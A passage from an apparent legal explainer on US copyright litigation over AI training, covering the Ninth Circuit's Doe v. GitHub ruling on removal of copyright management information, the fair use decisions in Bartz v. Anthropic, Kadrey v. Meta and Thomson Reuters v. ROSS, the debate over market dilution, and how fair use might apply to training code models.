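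The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, and the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, both warned about the effect on ordinary internet users. CCIA (2025) pointed out that people remove CMI when they make memes or edit pictures, and that AI services answer hundreds of millions of queries a day. The point about memes is weak, because most people who make them don't know that they are helping anyone infringe. The point about scale is better. If a service answered 300 million queries a day and one answer in 100,000 were a violation, the minimum damages would be $7.5 million a day.

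Bersh (2026), in a student note for the *Stanford Law Review*, proposed a compromise that applies only to language models. A developer would be liable when the output exactly matched the training data, because the removal of the notice is then clear and the developer could have prevented it. Bersh compares this to the allowances Section 1202 already makes for broadcasters who cannot comply for technical or financial reasons. Bersh also argues that a statute about notices should not settle the larger question of whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. That concern is sensible, but an exact-match rule would let a developer avoid liability by changing one character of each output.

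At the hearing in February 2026, the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, said that the companies had trained their programs "to ignore or remove the CMI". Judge Eric Miller was more interested in whether this was likely to harm anyone. Courthouse News quotes him telling Panuccio that the programmers had to show a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit. Panuccio replied that the evidence was in a GitHub repository containing his clients' code.

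### The ruling of September 2026

Miller wrote the opinion for a panel of three judges. Despite his doubts at the hearing, the court found that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Their complaint included examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of the named programmers' code, and they alleged that this would happen more often as models grew.

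This part of the ruling favours owners of code. They can sue in the Ninth Circuit without showing that the model has already output their code to someone else, provided they can show that it is likely to. In 2024, by contrast, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accused OpenAI of stripping copyright management information from their articles for training, because they had not shown that this had harmed them.

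The programmers then lost on the output theory. The statute applies to someone who removes or alters CMI, which requires an existing copy that has CMI. According to the programmers' own complaint, Copilot finds statistical patterns in code and uses them to predict the most likely continuation of a prompt. The Ninth Circuit concluded that, on that description, Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than deleting the notice from an existing file. The claim about distributing code without CMI also failed, because that part of the statute also requires that someone has removed or altered the CMI.

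The key sentence of the Ninth Circuit's opinion, which appears in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), says that it is not enough to allege that "a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" without facts that show its removal or alteration. This replaces the question that Tigar had sent up. Instead of comparing two pieces of code to see if they are identical, the judge asks what someone did to a copy. CCIA acknowledges that a close similarity between two works can still help to show that someone removed CMI from one of them.

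It is strange to call an "essentially verbatim" copy a new work, since ordinary copyright law would not treat it as one. But the court's conclusion does not really depend on that label. Someone who types out a poem from memory and leaves off the poet's name may well have infringed copyright, but has not removed the name from anything. The natural claim for a programmer whose code comes out of Copilot is therefore infringement, which raises the difficulties that the complaint had avoided: registration, fair use and the thin protection that copyright gives to functional code.

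Different facts could still satisfy the test. If a model reproduced a file with its copyright notice, and a filter added by the company deleted the notice before the user saw it, that would clearly be removal. The programmers might also have argued that notices were removed during the preparation of the training data, as they tried to do on appeal.

The court refused to consider this input theory because the programmers had forfeited it, meaning they had not raised it properly at the right time. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about what went into the AI. The forfeiture affects only this case, so other owners can still argue that a developer broke the law by deleting licence headers from its training files.

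Claims that a developer removed copyright notices from its training files have uncertain prospects. A federal judge in New York let the news site The Intercept pursue one against OpenAI, while Raw Story's similar claim failed. In California, a judge rejected such a claim against Meta in 2025 because he had already found that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, so there was no infringement for Meta to conceal by removing the notices. Butterick and Saveri had chosen section 1202 partly because they thought fair use did not apply to it, but on this reasoning a developer that wins on fair use also defeats a section 1202 claim about its training files.

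### Effects on other cases and the remaining claims

The Ninth Circuit adopted the industry groups' reading of section 1202(b), but not the argument in their brief that this kind of training is fair use. CCIA presents the ruling as an adoption of the groups' position, and its headline, "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training in DMCA Case", goes too far. CCIA does add that the decision is not a blanket defence and that AI-generated code can still lead to liability.

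Even so, the ruling binds federal district judges in nine western states, including California, where OpenAI and several of its main competitors have their headquarters. A group of music publishers is suing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in California over song lyrics, and their suit includes a claim about missing CMI. Anthropic drew the judge's attention to the ruling one day after it was issued, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The judge had not decided the point by the time both sides' motions were due for a hearing on 21 October. Unlike the programmers, the publishers have also sued for infringement, so losing the CMI claim would not end their case.

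Judges in New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. They may find its reasoning persuasive, but most of the New York claims are for infringement, on which *Doe v. GitHub* offers no guidance.

The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract. They allege that the companies broke the open-source licences by leaving out the credits, and that GitHub sold licensed code contrary to its own terms. Neither claim depends on the removal of CMI, so the loss on appeal does not defeat them.

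The contract claims also have serious problems. As in *Jacobsen*, the loss from a missing credit on free software is hard to value in money, and no minimum award applies, so there is no equivalent of the $9 billion calculation. The companies can also argue that a few matching lines are not the "substantial portions" that must carry a notice under the MIT licence.

If training and output are fair use, the companies can also argue that they never needed the licences and so never agreed to their terms. The programmers' best answer is that GitHub, at least, has a direct agreement with each user through its terms of service. The other two defendants have a stronger position here. Any of the three could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract claims, as Tigar held it does for most of the other state-law claims.

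The programmers had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, unless it gave them longer. Press coverage mentions no such petition and no new decision by Tigar. If they did not file a petition, they have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Without further review, only a contract dispute before Tigar remains, and he has not yet allowed the programmers to represent anyone but themselves.

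## What have US courts said about AI training and fair use?

Three US courts have decided whether a company's AI training was fair use, and none of the cases involved code. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their language models. In September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's work.

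All three rulings came at summary judgment, when a judge decides an issue without a trial because nobody disputes the important facts. Other judges do not have to follow a trial judge's reasoning, though they may find it persuasive. The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but it concerned a search tool that did not generate new text. No appeals court has ruled on training a model that generates new text, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the question as still unsettled in November.

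### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Later it bought millions of printed ones, scanned them and threw the paper away. It kept the files from both sources in a central library and chose books for training from it. The authors did not claim that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their work.

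Judge William Alsup ruled on each use of the books separately. He held that the training was fair use and called it transformative, "spectacularly so", because learning from books to write new text is a very different purpose from that of the books themselves. He held that the scanning was fair because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed. But he held that fair use did not cover the pirated library. Anthropic meant to keep those books permanently, including some it had decided not to train on, so it could not justify the whole library as a step in training.

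The authors also argued that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do so.

That comparison is the weakest part of the ruling. A child who learns from novels may write a few books in a lifetime, while millions of people can use a model to write books at once, and the company that copied the novels sells them access. Judge Vince Chhabria made a similar criticism in the Meta case two days later.

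AI companies also object to Alsup's ruling on Anthropic's pirated library. Fair use matters only to someone who lacks permission, so if training is fair, it is not obvious why downloading the books should count as a separate wrong. Chhabria likewise judged Meta's downloads from pirate sites by their ultimate purpose, which was training. Alsup's approach is more convincing for the books that Anthropic kept without training on them than for those it used for training.

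No appeals court reviewed either point, because Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and eleven other authors sued Meta over the books it had used to train its Llama models. Meta had looked into buying licences for books before it turned to pirate libraries. Like Alsup, Chhabria found the training highly transformative. He gave more weight to the fourth factor, the effect on the market, and described three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

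1. The model could reproduce the book, or something very close to it, so that readers need not buy it.
2. The author could lose the fee that the company would have paid for a training licence.
3. The model could help people produce so many competing books that the original sells fewer copies, even if none of them copies it.

The authors failed to show that Llama reproduced their books. Even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words from any of them. Chhabria rejected the argument about lost licence fees as circular, since any owner can say that a user should have paid for the use in dispute. He thought the authors could have won by arguing that books generated with Llama would compete with theirs, but they barely mentioned this and offered no evidence for it. Meta had expert evidence that Llama had not reduced their sales.

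Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta but made clear that he did not consider its training lawful in general. The ruling covers only the thirteen authors. He expected that in other cases developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" to train on their work. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the decision as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering by the plaintiffs.

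Fair use is a defence, so Meta had to prove it. Procedurally, though, once Meta had produced evidence that sales had not fallen, the authors needed evidence of their own to create a dispute for a jury. A plausible theory of harm was not enough, which the authors' supporters may find odd if the judge thought that this kind of training would usually harm the market.

Meta's supporters object to the judge discussing competing books at all. Because Meta won, that discussion was dictum, a remark that the judge did not need for his decision and that no other court has to follow. Neither side had fully argued the issue when he wrote it.

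The fair use ruling has not reached an appeals court. According to Contreras's July 2026 summary, there was no early appeal and a trial on the remaining issues was scheduled. The main one is whether Meta distributed pirated books to others while downloading them. The authors can still appeal the fair use ruling when the case ends.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds short summaries of the points of law, called headnotes, to court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes, which Westlaw's editors write.

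ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo had one question and four to six passages marked great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passage marked "great" was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

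ROSS's expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memos followed closely, even though the court opinions were worded quite differently. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the texts and found that for 2,243 of the headnotes, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In 2023 he had declined to decide fair use without a jury, but he later reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters on that question (Bibas, 2025). He then allowed an early appeal because he considered the issues "hard" (Dunning and Bepko, *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, 2026).

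The Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. Brinsa (2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each fair use factor in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

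ROSS mainly argued that its purpose was different, because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers while ROSS used them only in training and never showed them to anybody. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but it compared the final products. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court found ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

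ROSS relied on the Google Books case, in which the Second Circuit had allowed Google to scan whole libraries to build a search engine. The Third Circuit replied that searching for books is a different purpose from reading them, and that the search engine could lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS wanted customers to leave Westlaw. ROSS also cited cases in which companies had copied software to make compatible products, but those companies had needed to copy to reach parts of the program that copyright does not protect. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court held that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying".

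The court found that the nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the amount copied, ROSS pointed out that it had used less than one in a thousand of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court answered that ROSS had taken more than it needed, and that each headnote is a complete work. Bibas had decided this factor in ROSS's favour. The market factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

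#### Criticism of the ruling

Authors Alliance objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied merger, the rule about ideas that can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force because Westlaw tells its editors to keep a headnote within 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's own language, which leaves them few choices. But all 2,243 headnotes differed from the opinions they summarised, so there were at least two ways to state each point. The court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word would qualify for copyright.

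Critics of the trial ruling can point out that ROSS's customers never received any of Thomson Reuters' expression. After the ruling, the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World remarked that ROSS's search engine had produced only quotations from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the copyright scholar Sag (2025) criticized Judge Bibas for not addressing cases that excused similar copying, such as those on plagiarism detectors and library scanning. Sag also found Bibas's distinction between generative and other AI unclear. If the concern is that AI might give away an author's expression, a chatbot seems riskier than a search engine that can only quote judges.

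The Third Circuit addressed library scanning, but it distinguished Google Books largely because ROSS was a competitor. It then counted competition against ROSS again under the market factor, which a critic could fairly call double counting.

#### Does the ruling reach generative AI?

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's AI was not generative. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow ruling and conceded in its brief that there "may be factual circumstances where such copying is a fair use" (quoted in *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, Practice Source). Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes two other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The headnotes show relatively little creativity, and ROSS competed more directly with the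 company it had copied.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Those defendants have some reason to worry, because the court in *Thomson Reuters* looked past the training step to the purpose of the finished product. For a chatbot, the result of this test depends on how broadly a judge describes that purpose. A chatbot that drafts emails, translates and answers questions serves a different purpose from a novel, which entertains, but it informs people about current events as a newspaper does when somebody asks it about the news.

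The ruling may also affect companies based outside the Third Circuit, because many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a copyright owner who likes the decision can often sue them. ROSS has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, or longer if it has asked the Third Circuit to reconsider.

### The dispute over market dilution

The argument about competing books in *Kadrey* is now called market dilution, and two parts of the federal government disagree about it. Under the fourth fair use factor, market harm usually comes from a substitute that people read or buy instead of the original. Under the dilution theory, a judge also counts sales lost to AI-generated works that copy nothing from the original.

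Suppose readers buy 100,000 romance novels a month, spread evenly over 1,000 titles, so each title sells 100 copies. AI users then publish another 1,000 novels, and readers buy no more books than before. Each title now sells 50 copies, so the human authors have lost half their sales even though none of the new novels repeats a sentence from theirs.

Chhabria thought that AI-generated books would take few sales from well-known authors, whose readers look for them by name, but could crowd out new authors.

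#### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory in its May 2025 study of AI training, about six weeks before *Kadrey*. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if the model cannot reproduce portions of the works. It thought fair use unlikely for a company that copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content when it could reasonably have bought licences. The Office expected many cases to fall in between.

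The Copyright Office acknowledged that market dilution was uncharted territory for the courts. Its argument starts from the statute, which covers any effect on the potential market and does not require that the harm come from a similar work. Copyright exists to give people a reason to create, and authors lose that reason if a model trained on their books draws away their readers.

The day after the Office released the report, the Trump administration dismissed its head, Shira Perlmutter. She is contesting her removal in court.

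#### The Justice Department's statement

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the New York litigation against OpenAI, argues that training a language model on copyrighted text is fair use and that dilution does not count as market harm.

The Department's main argument is that training and output are separate uses. In its view, training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace a newspaper or novel. If a model later reproduces an article, the owner can sue over that output. Output that copies no protected expression is lawful competition, because copyright does not protect genres. The Department's lawyers cite the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. They argue that, on Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

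The Department also argues on policy grounds that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, and that the fees would mostly go to established media companies. It takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

The Department's strict separation of training from output is inconsistent. When it judges training, it excludes the harm done by a model's output but counts the benefits of that output, such as help with writing stories and songs, in training's favour. If a judge may consider how people benefit from using the model, it is hard to see why the judge must ignore the harm to authors.

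Sag agrees with most of the statement but finds the separation too categorical. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. Its output would obviously help a judge determine why the developer copied the books. Sag accepts that rare, forced reproduction of a few passages is weak evidence of the purpose of training.

Even so, the Department has the stronger argument on existing precedent. In Google Books, the Second Circuit held that lost sales matter only if the use offers a significant substitute for the author's protected expression. Chhabria himself acknowledged that dilution had never made a difference in a case. He thought this was because no earlier technology had let anyone turn copied books into an unlimited supply of competing ones.

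Owners also have difficulty proving that the copying caused them harm. If Meta had left one author's novel out of the training data, Llama would have written competing novels just as well, so copying that novel arguably did not harm its author. Owners can reply that the Supreme Court tells judges to ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. A model trained on no novels would presumably write poor ones. The outcome may therefore depend on whether a judge considers the effect of copying one book or of copying all of them.

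#### Why neither document binds a court

The Copyright Office's study is advice, not a regulation. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency's reading. The Justice Department cites this decision against the Office, but the decision applies equally to the Department's own reading of section 107.

Federal law lets the Justice Department send lawyers to any pending case in which the United States has an interest, without the judge's permission. What they file is still only an argument from a non-party. Sag calls the filing a huge victory for OpenAI and the AI industry, but notes that the judge is free to ignore it.

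ROSS drew the Third Circuit's attention to the statement to help its defence. Thomson Reuters replied on 10 September that the statement did not support that defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against ROSS on 29 September.

### Cases awaiting a decision

Music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic, alleging that it infringed their copyrights by copying the lyrics of 499 songs to train Claude, and that it infringes again when Claude outputs them. Both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee in California for summary judgment. The publishers' motion asks her to reject fair use for both the training and the outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic answers that it trained on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works,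 and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyric outputs.

Anthropic has said that it has no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. In a reply filed in August, the publishers argue that a company with no need to copy a work has no excuse for copying it. The Third Circuit's remark about ease and necessity six weeks later gives this argument some support, although it does not bind a judge in California. Anthropic can answer that almost no single work is necessary to train a language model, but that a very large number of them together are. If the publishers' argument succeeded, nearly every copyright owner could use it.

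At a hearing on 21 October, Lee seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another on 30 October, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, Law360 reports. On 4 November a federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 other songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360. No fair use decision in the 499-song case had come to light by early December.

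The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York are much larger. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen cases by authors and news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). He had not ruled when that report was published.

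Stein must follow the Second Circuit's Google Books decision, which did not bind Alsup, Chhabria or the Third Circuit. This probably helps OpenAI on dilution. It may help less with the claim that ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, since the Second Circuit approved Google's scanning partly because Google showed users only small snippets. Whoever loses will probably appeal, which could produce the first appeals court ruling on generative AI training.

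Owners continue to sue, with eight new AI copyright suits filed in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

| Case | Use | Outcome | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, trial court, June 2025 | Training Claude on books | Fair | Very different purpose, and no claim of infringing output |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought | Fair | Each file replaced a paper copy |
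| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Building a permanent library of pirated books | Not fair | The library was a separate use from training |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, trial court, June 2025 | Training Llama on books | Fair for these authors | They offered no evidence of dilution |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Training a legal search tool on 2,243 headnotes | Not fair | Same purpose as Westlaw, and a direct competitor |
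| Music publishers v. Anthropic, trial court | Training Claude on the lyrics of 499 songs, and its outputs | Undecided | Hearings in October 2026 |
| OpenAI litigation, trial court | Training on books and news articles, and related claims | Undecided | Summary judgment motions pending |

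## Would training on code pass the fair use test?

Court rulings on AI training so far have concerned books and legal summaries. Many earlier fair use rulings on computer programs favoured the copier. Companies that train code models would rely mainly on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Neither case involved a machine that writes programs, so a judge would have to decide how much of their reasoning applies to code models.

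### Two decisions about copying code

Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. It bought a console and three of Sega's game cartridges. The cartridges held object code, the ones and zeros that a console runs, which people cannot practically read, so Accolade's engineers copied the programs and translated them back into a readable form, a process called disassembly. They worked out what a game needed to run on the console, described it in a manual that contained none of Sega's code, and used the manual to write their own games.

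In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that Accolade's copying of Sega's code was fair use. Reinhardt's opinion allows disassembly when the copier has a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts of the program that copyright does not protect. If Sega could forbid disassembly, it would in practice own those parts too. The decision still binds federal trial judges in California, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta.

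The Federal Circuit had taken the same view of disassembly about a month earlier, as the online treatise Digital Law Online notes. In that case, Atari was trying to make games for Nintendo's console. Atari lost anyway because its lawyers had obtained Nintendo's source code from the Copyright Office with a false statement. Developers who download public repositories don't have this problem, but one who trained on leaked code might.

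The dispute between Google and Oracle was about Java, a programming language that comes with a large library of ready-made functions. When Google built Android, its operating system for phones, it wanted Java programmers to be able to use the function names they already knew. It copied the declaring code, the lines that name each function and state what goes in and what comes out. Google's engineers then wrote their own implementing code, the lines that do the work. In this short function, Google would have copied only the first line:

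```java
public static int max(int x, int y) {
    if (x > y) return x;
    else return y;
}
```

In *Google LLC v. Oracle America*, the Supreme Court held 6–2 that Google's copying was fair use because Google had taken only what programmers needed to use their existing skills on a new platform. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code, or 0.4% of the Java library.

The decision left a lot open. The justices only assumed that the code was copyrightable, and the Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) describes the holding as relatively narrow in formal terms. Most importantly, the case did not involve copying implementing code, which makes up most of what a code model trains on. A copyright owner could point out that Google wrote its own implementing code.

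### Purpose

Owners of code would ask the judge to compare the finished products, as the Third Circuit did in the ROSS case. People publish code to make computers do useful things, and the code a model produces serves the same purpose. Google's book search could lead a reader to a bookshop, but a programmer who gets a working function from a model has no reason to visit the repository. Owners would also cite the Supreme Court's Warhol decision, in which the Warhol foundation lost because it had licensed a portrait of Prince to a magazine, as photographers do with their pictures of him.

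Developers would answer that the model learns how people write programs in general. A date-reading library only reads dates, but a model trained on that library and millions of other files can write payroll software in a different language. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* accepted a similar argument about prose.

Sharing a function with the original does not rule out fair use, either. Google used the declaring code for the same thing as its creators had, but the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc* (2021), notes that the justices did not think this was enough to decide the question of purpose. The Department of Justice argues that if Google's use was transformative, training must be too. That inference is a little hasty, since part of Google's justification was that it had copied only the lines programmers needed.

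How much a program's purpose overlaps with a code model's depends on the program. A computer game has almost no purpose in common with a code model, but a collection of small ready-made functions saves programmers from writing the code themselves, as a code model does. The nearest equivalent to ROSS would be a company that built a coding assistant by copying the worked examples a rival had written to train its own. Few repositories are like that, so for most public code the purpose of training probably favours the model's developer.

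An output that repeats someone's code is much harder to defend. A user who receives another programmer's 200-line function will use it for its original purpose, and the model's developer cannot justify the copy by saying that the model has learned patterns.

### Nature

Anthropic and Meta won on training even though the nature of the books counted against them. Code is more functional than books, so a company that trains on code starts from a better position.

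*Sega* helps model developers less than one might expect. Reinhardt gave computer programs less protection than novels because nobody could examine the unprotected parts of object code without copying it. But anyone can read source code in a public repository and see how the program works. A model developer would have to argue that training is another way to reach the ideas in the code, and that a model cannot learn from a file without a copy.

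*Google v. Oracle* helps owners in one respect. The majority thought that declaring code was further from the core of copyright than most programs. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the two main reasons were that declaring code is bound up with ideas nobody can own and that much of its value comes from the time programmers have spent learning it. Neither reason applies as strongly to implementing code, which programmers seldom need to memorise. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, thought both kinds of code deserved the same protection. On either view, implementing code, which is most of what models train on, has at least as much protection as the declaring code Google copied.

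Code owners also can't use an argument that helped Thomson Reuters at trial. Bibas set the software cases aside because he was dealing with legal text, according to the law firm Jenner's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, and that reason doesn't apply to code. Code owners can still use the Third Circuit's argument about necessity.

The nature of the work seldom decides a case. The judges in the ROSS appeal spent much of the hearing on whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*).

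### Amount

Developers copy whole files to train code models, but that alone does not rule out fair use. Accolade copied entire programs, and Reinhardt gave this "very little weight" because Accolade's final use of them was so limited. In 2026, the Third Circuit excused full copying by UpCodes, a website that posts building codes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) explains that UpCodes could reproduce entire technical standards because people must read all of a standard to comply with the law that adopts it.

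Judges disagree about how to assess the amount copied. In the ROSS trial ruling, Bibas looked at how much of the copied work reached the public, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. The Third Circuit asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed. A company whose code model rarely reproduces its training data would do well under Bibas's approach, but under the Third Circuit's it would have to explain why it could not train on less.

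Owners have a good argument on that point. Licence filtering left only 3 of the 28 terabytes in the first version of The Stack. The owner of an excluded file could compare those 3 terabytes to the free judicial opinions that ROSS ignored. The developer would need evidence that the other 25 made its model better. It could train one model on each set and compare them, although a large difference would also show how much it had gained from code it had no permission to use.

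Comments are especially difficult because copyright protects them more clearly than the rest of a program. They are also some of the most useful text for training, since they explain in English what the code does. A developer could delete them from the training data, but its model would have fewer examples of how a request in English relates to code.

### Market effect

The owner of a program could claim the three kinds of harm that Chhabria described for books: lost sales, lost fees for training licences, and dilution. A judge might treat these harms quite differently for code.

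#### Lost sales of the program

Suppose 2,000 companies each pay $500 a year for a library that produces business reports, and 600 cancel because their programmers can get what they need from a code model. The model gives ten of those companies long passages of the library's own code, and gives the other 590 new code that does the same job.

The owner has lost $300,000 a year, but only $5,000 of it went to a substitute that copied the library's expression. The rest went to programs that do the same thing with different code, which is lawful competition.

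*Sega* supports this distinction. Reinhardt saw no reason to assume that Accolade's games had hurt sales of Sega's, since a sports fan might buy both *Mike Ditka Power Football* and *Joe Montana Football*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Sega Enters. Ltd. v. Accolade, Inc* calls Accolade a market competitor that had created its own games. The comparison is imperfect because nobody who has a free replacement for the reporting library will also pay for the original. The library's owner therefore loses more than Sega did, but still because the replacement performs the same function.

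Even a documented loss of licence income may not defeat a fair use defence. Thomas wrote in his dissent in *Google v. Oracle* that Amazon, which had paid for Java in its Kindle e-readers, used Android's free availability to negotiate a 97.5% discount. The majority still ruled for Google. It relied on evidence that Java's owner had been poorly placed to succeed in smartphones, and reasoned that much of what Oracle stood to gain came from programmers' investment in learning Java.

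Most public repositories have no sales to lose, but some companies give a program away under the GPL and sell a separate licence to customers who do not want the GPL's conditions. If a model reproduced a large part of such a program, customers could get the code without paying or accepting those conditions. The lost sales would probably be the best claim of market harm that an open-source company could make.

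#### Lost fees for training licences

An owner can also argue that the developer should have paid for permission to train. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular in *Kadrey*. Bibas accepted it in the ROSS case because he considered a potential market for AI training data sufficient, and ROSS had not shown that there was none. The law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) covers his change of mind.

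The parties argued about this again on appeal. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters pointed out that ROSS had paid a contractor for training data after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. ROSS replied that nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Lawrence Spiwak, who heads a policy institute that filed a brief in the case, told Jahner that licences for training data should count as a market because AI companies already pay for them.

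The Second Circuit partly addressed the problem of circularity in a 1994 case against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted only lost fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Texaco lost partly because a clearinghouse already sold licences for photocopying. The owner of a public repository would need to show that something similar exists or is likely for code. That would be hard, because the rights belong to millions of people, and a single file may have several authors.

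Existing deals for training data do not settle whether training is fair use. The Department of Justice notes that publishers can sell AI companies access to paywalled or real-time material whether or not it is. A software company that sells access to its private repositories may likewise be charging for access to the code rather than for permission to copy it.

GitHub's terms also make the owners' claim harder, because since April 2026 they have let GitHub and Microsoft train on users' public code without payment. An AI company could cite this as evidence that the going rate is zero. The owners could reply that they get free hosting from GitHub and nothing from its competitors. The claim is therefore strongest for owners who have sold a training licence, or at least received a serious offer for one.

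#### Dilution

Market dilution seems to fit software better than books. Programmers usually choose a library because it works, and many could not name its author, whereas readers look for their favourite novelists by name. If AI users publish thousands of new libraries, the existing ones may lose users quickly.

The legal argument is weaker for software, though. People buy a novel largely for its expression, which copyright protects, so a competing novel attracts them with the same kind of thing even if it copies nothing. One program replaces another by doing the same job, and section 102(b) excludes that job from copyright. If a judge counted sales lost this way, the owner of a program would get some of the benefits of a patent without having to show that it had invented anything.

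Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, told Jahner that both Chhabria and Bibas were wrong to consider competition from output that does not infringe. In her view, courts have historically been concerned with competition from substantially similar works. Copyright owners can reply with Chhabria's point about scale, which did not arise in *Sega* because Accolade's engineers had to write each game themselves.

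Under *Google v. Oracle*, judges can also weigh the public benefits of the copying against the owner's loss. The majority counted it in Google's favour that new programs could reach the market more easily. A developer could make the same argument about AI-written software, and the evidence of dilution would then become evidence of public benefit. For code, dilution therefore looks like the legally weakest of the owner's three claims, even though it may cause the largest losses.

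### Harm to a work and harm to a worker

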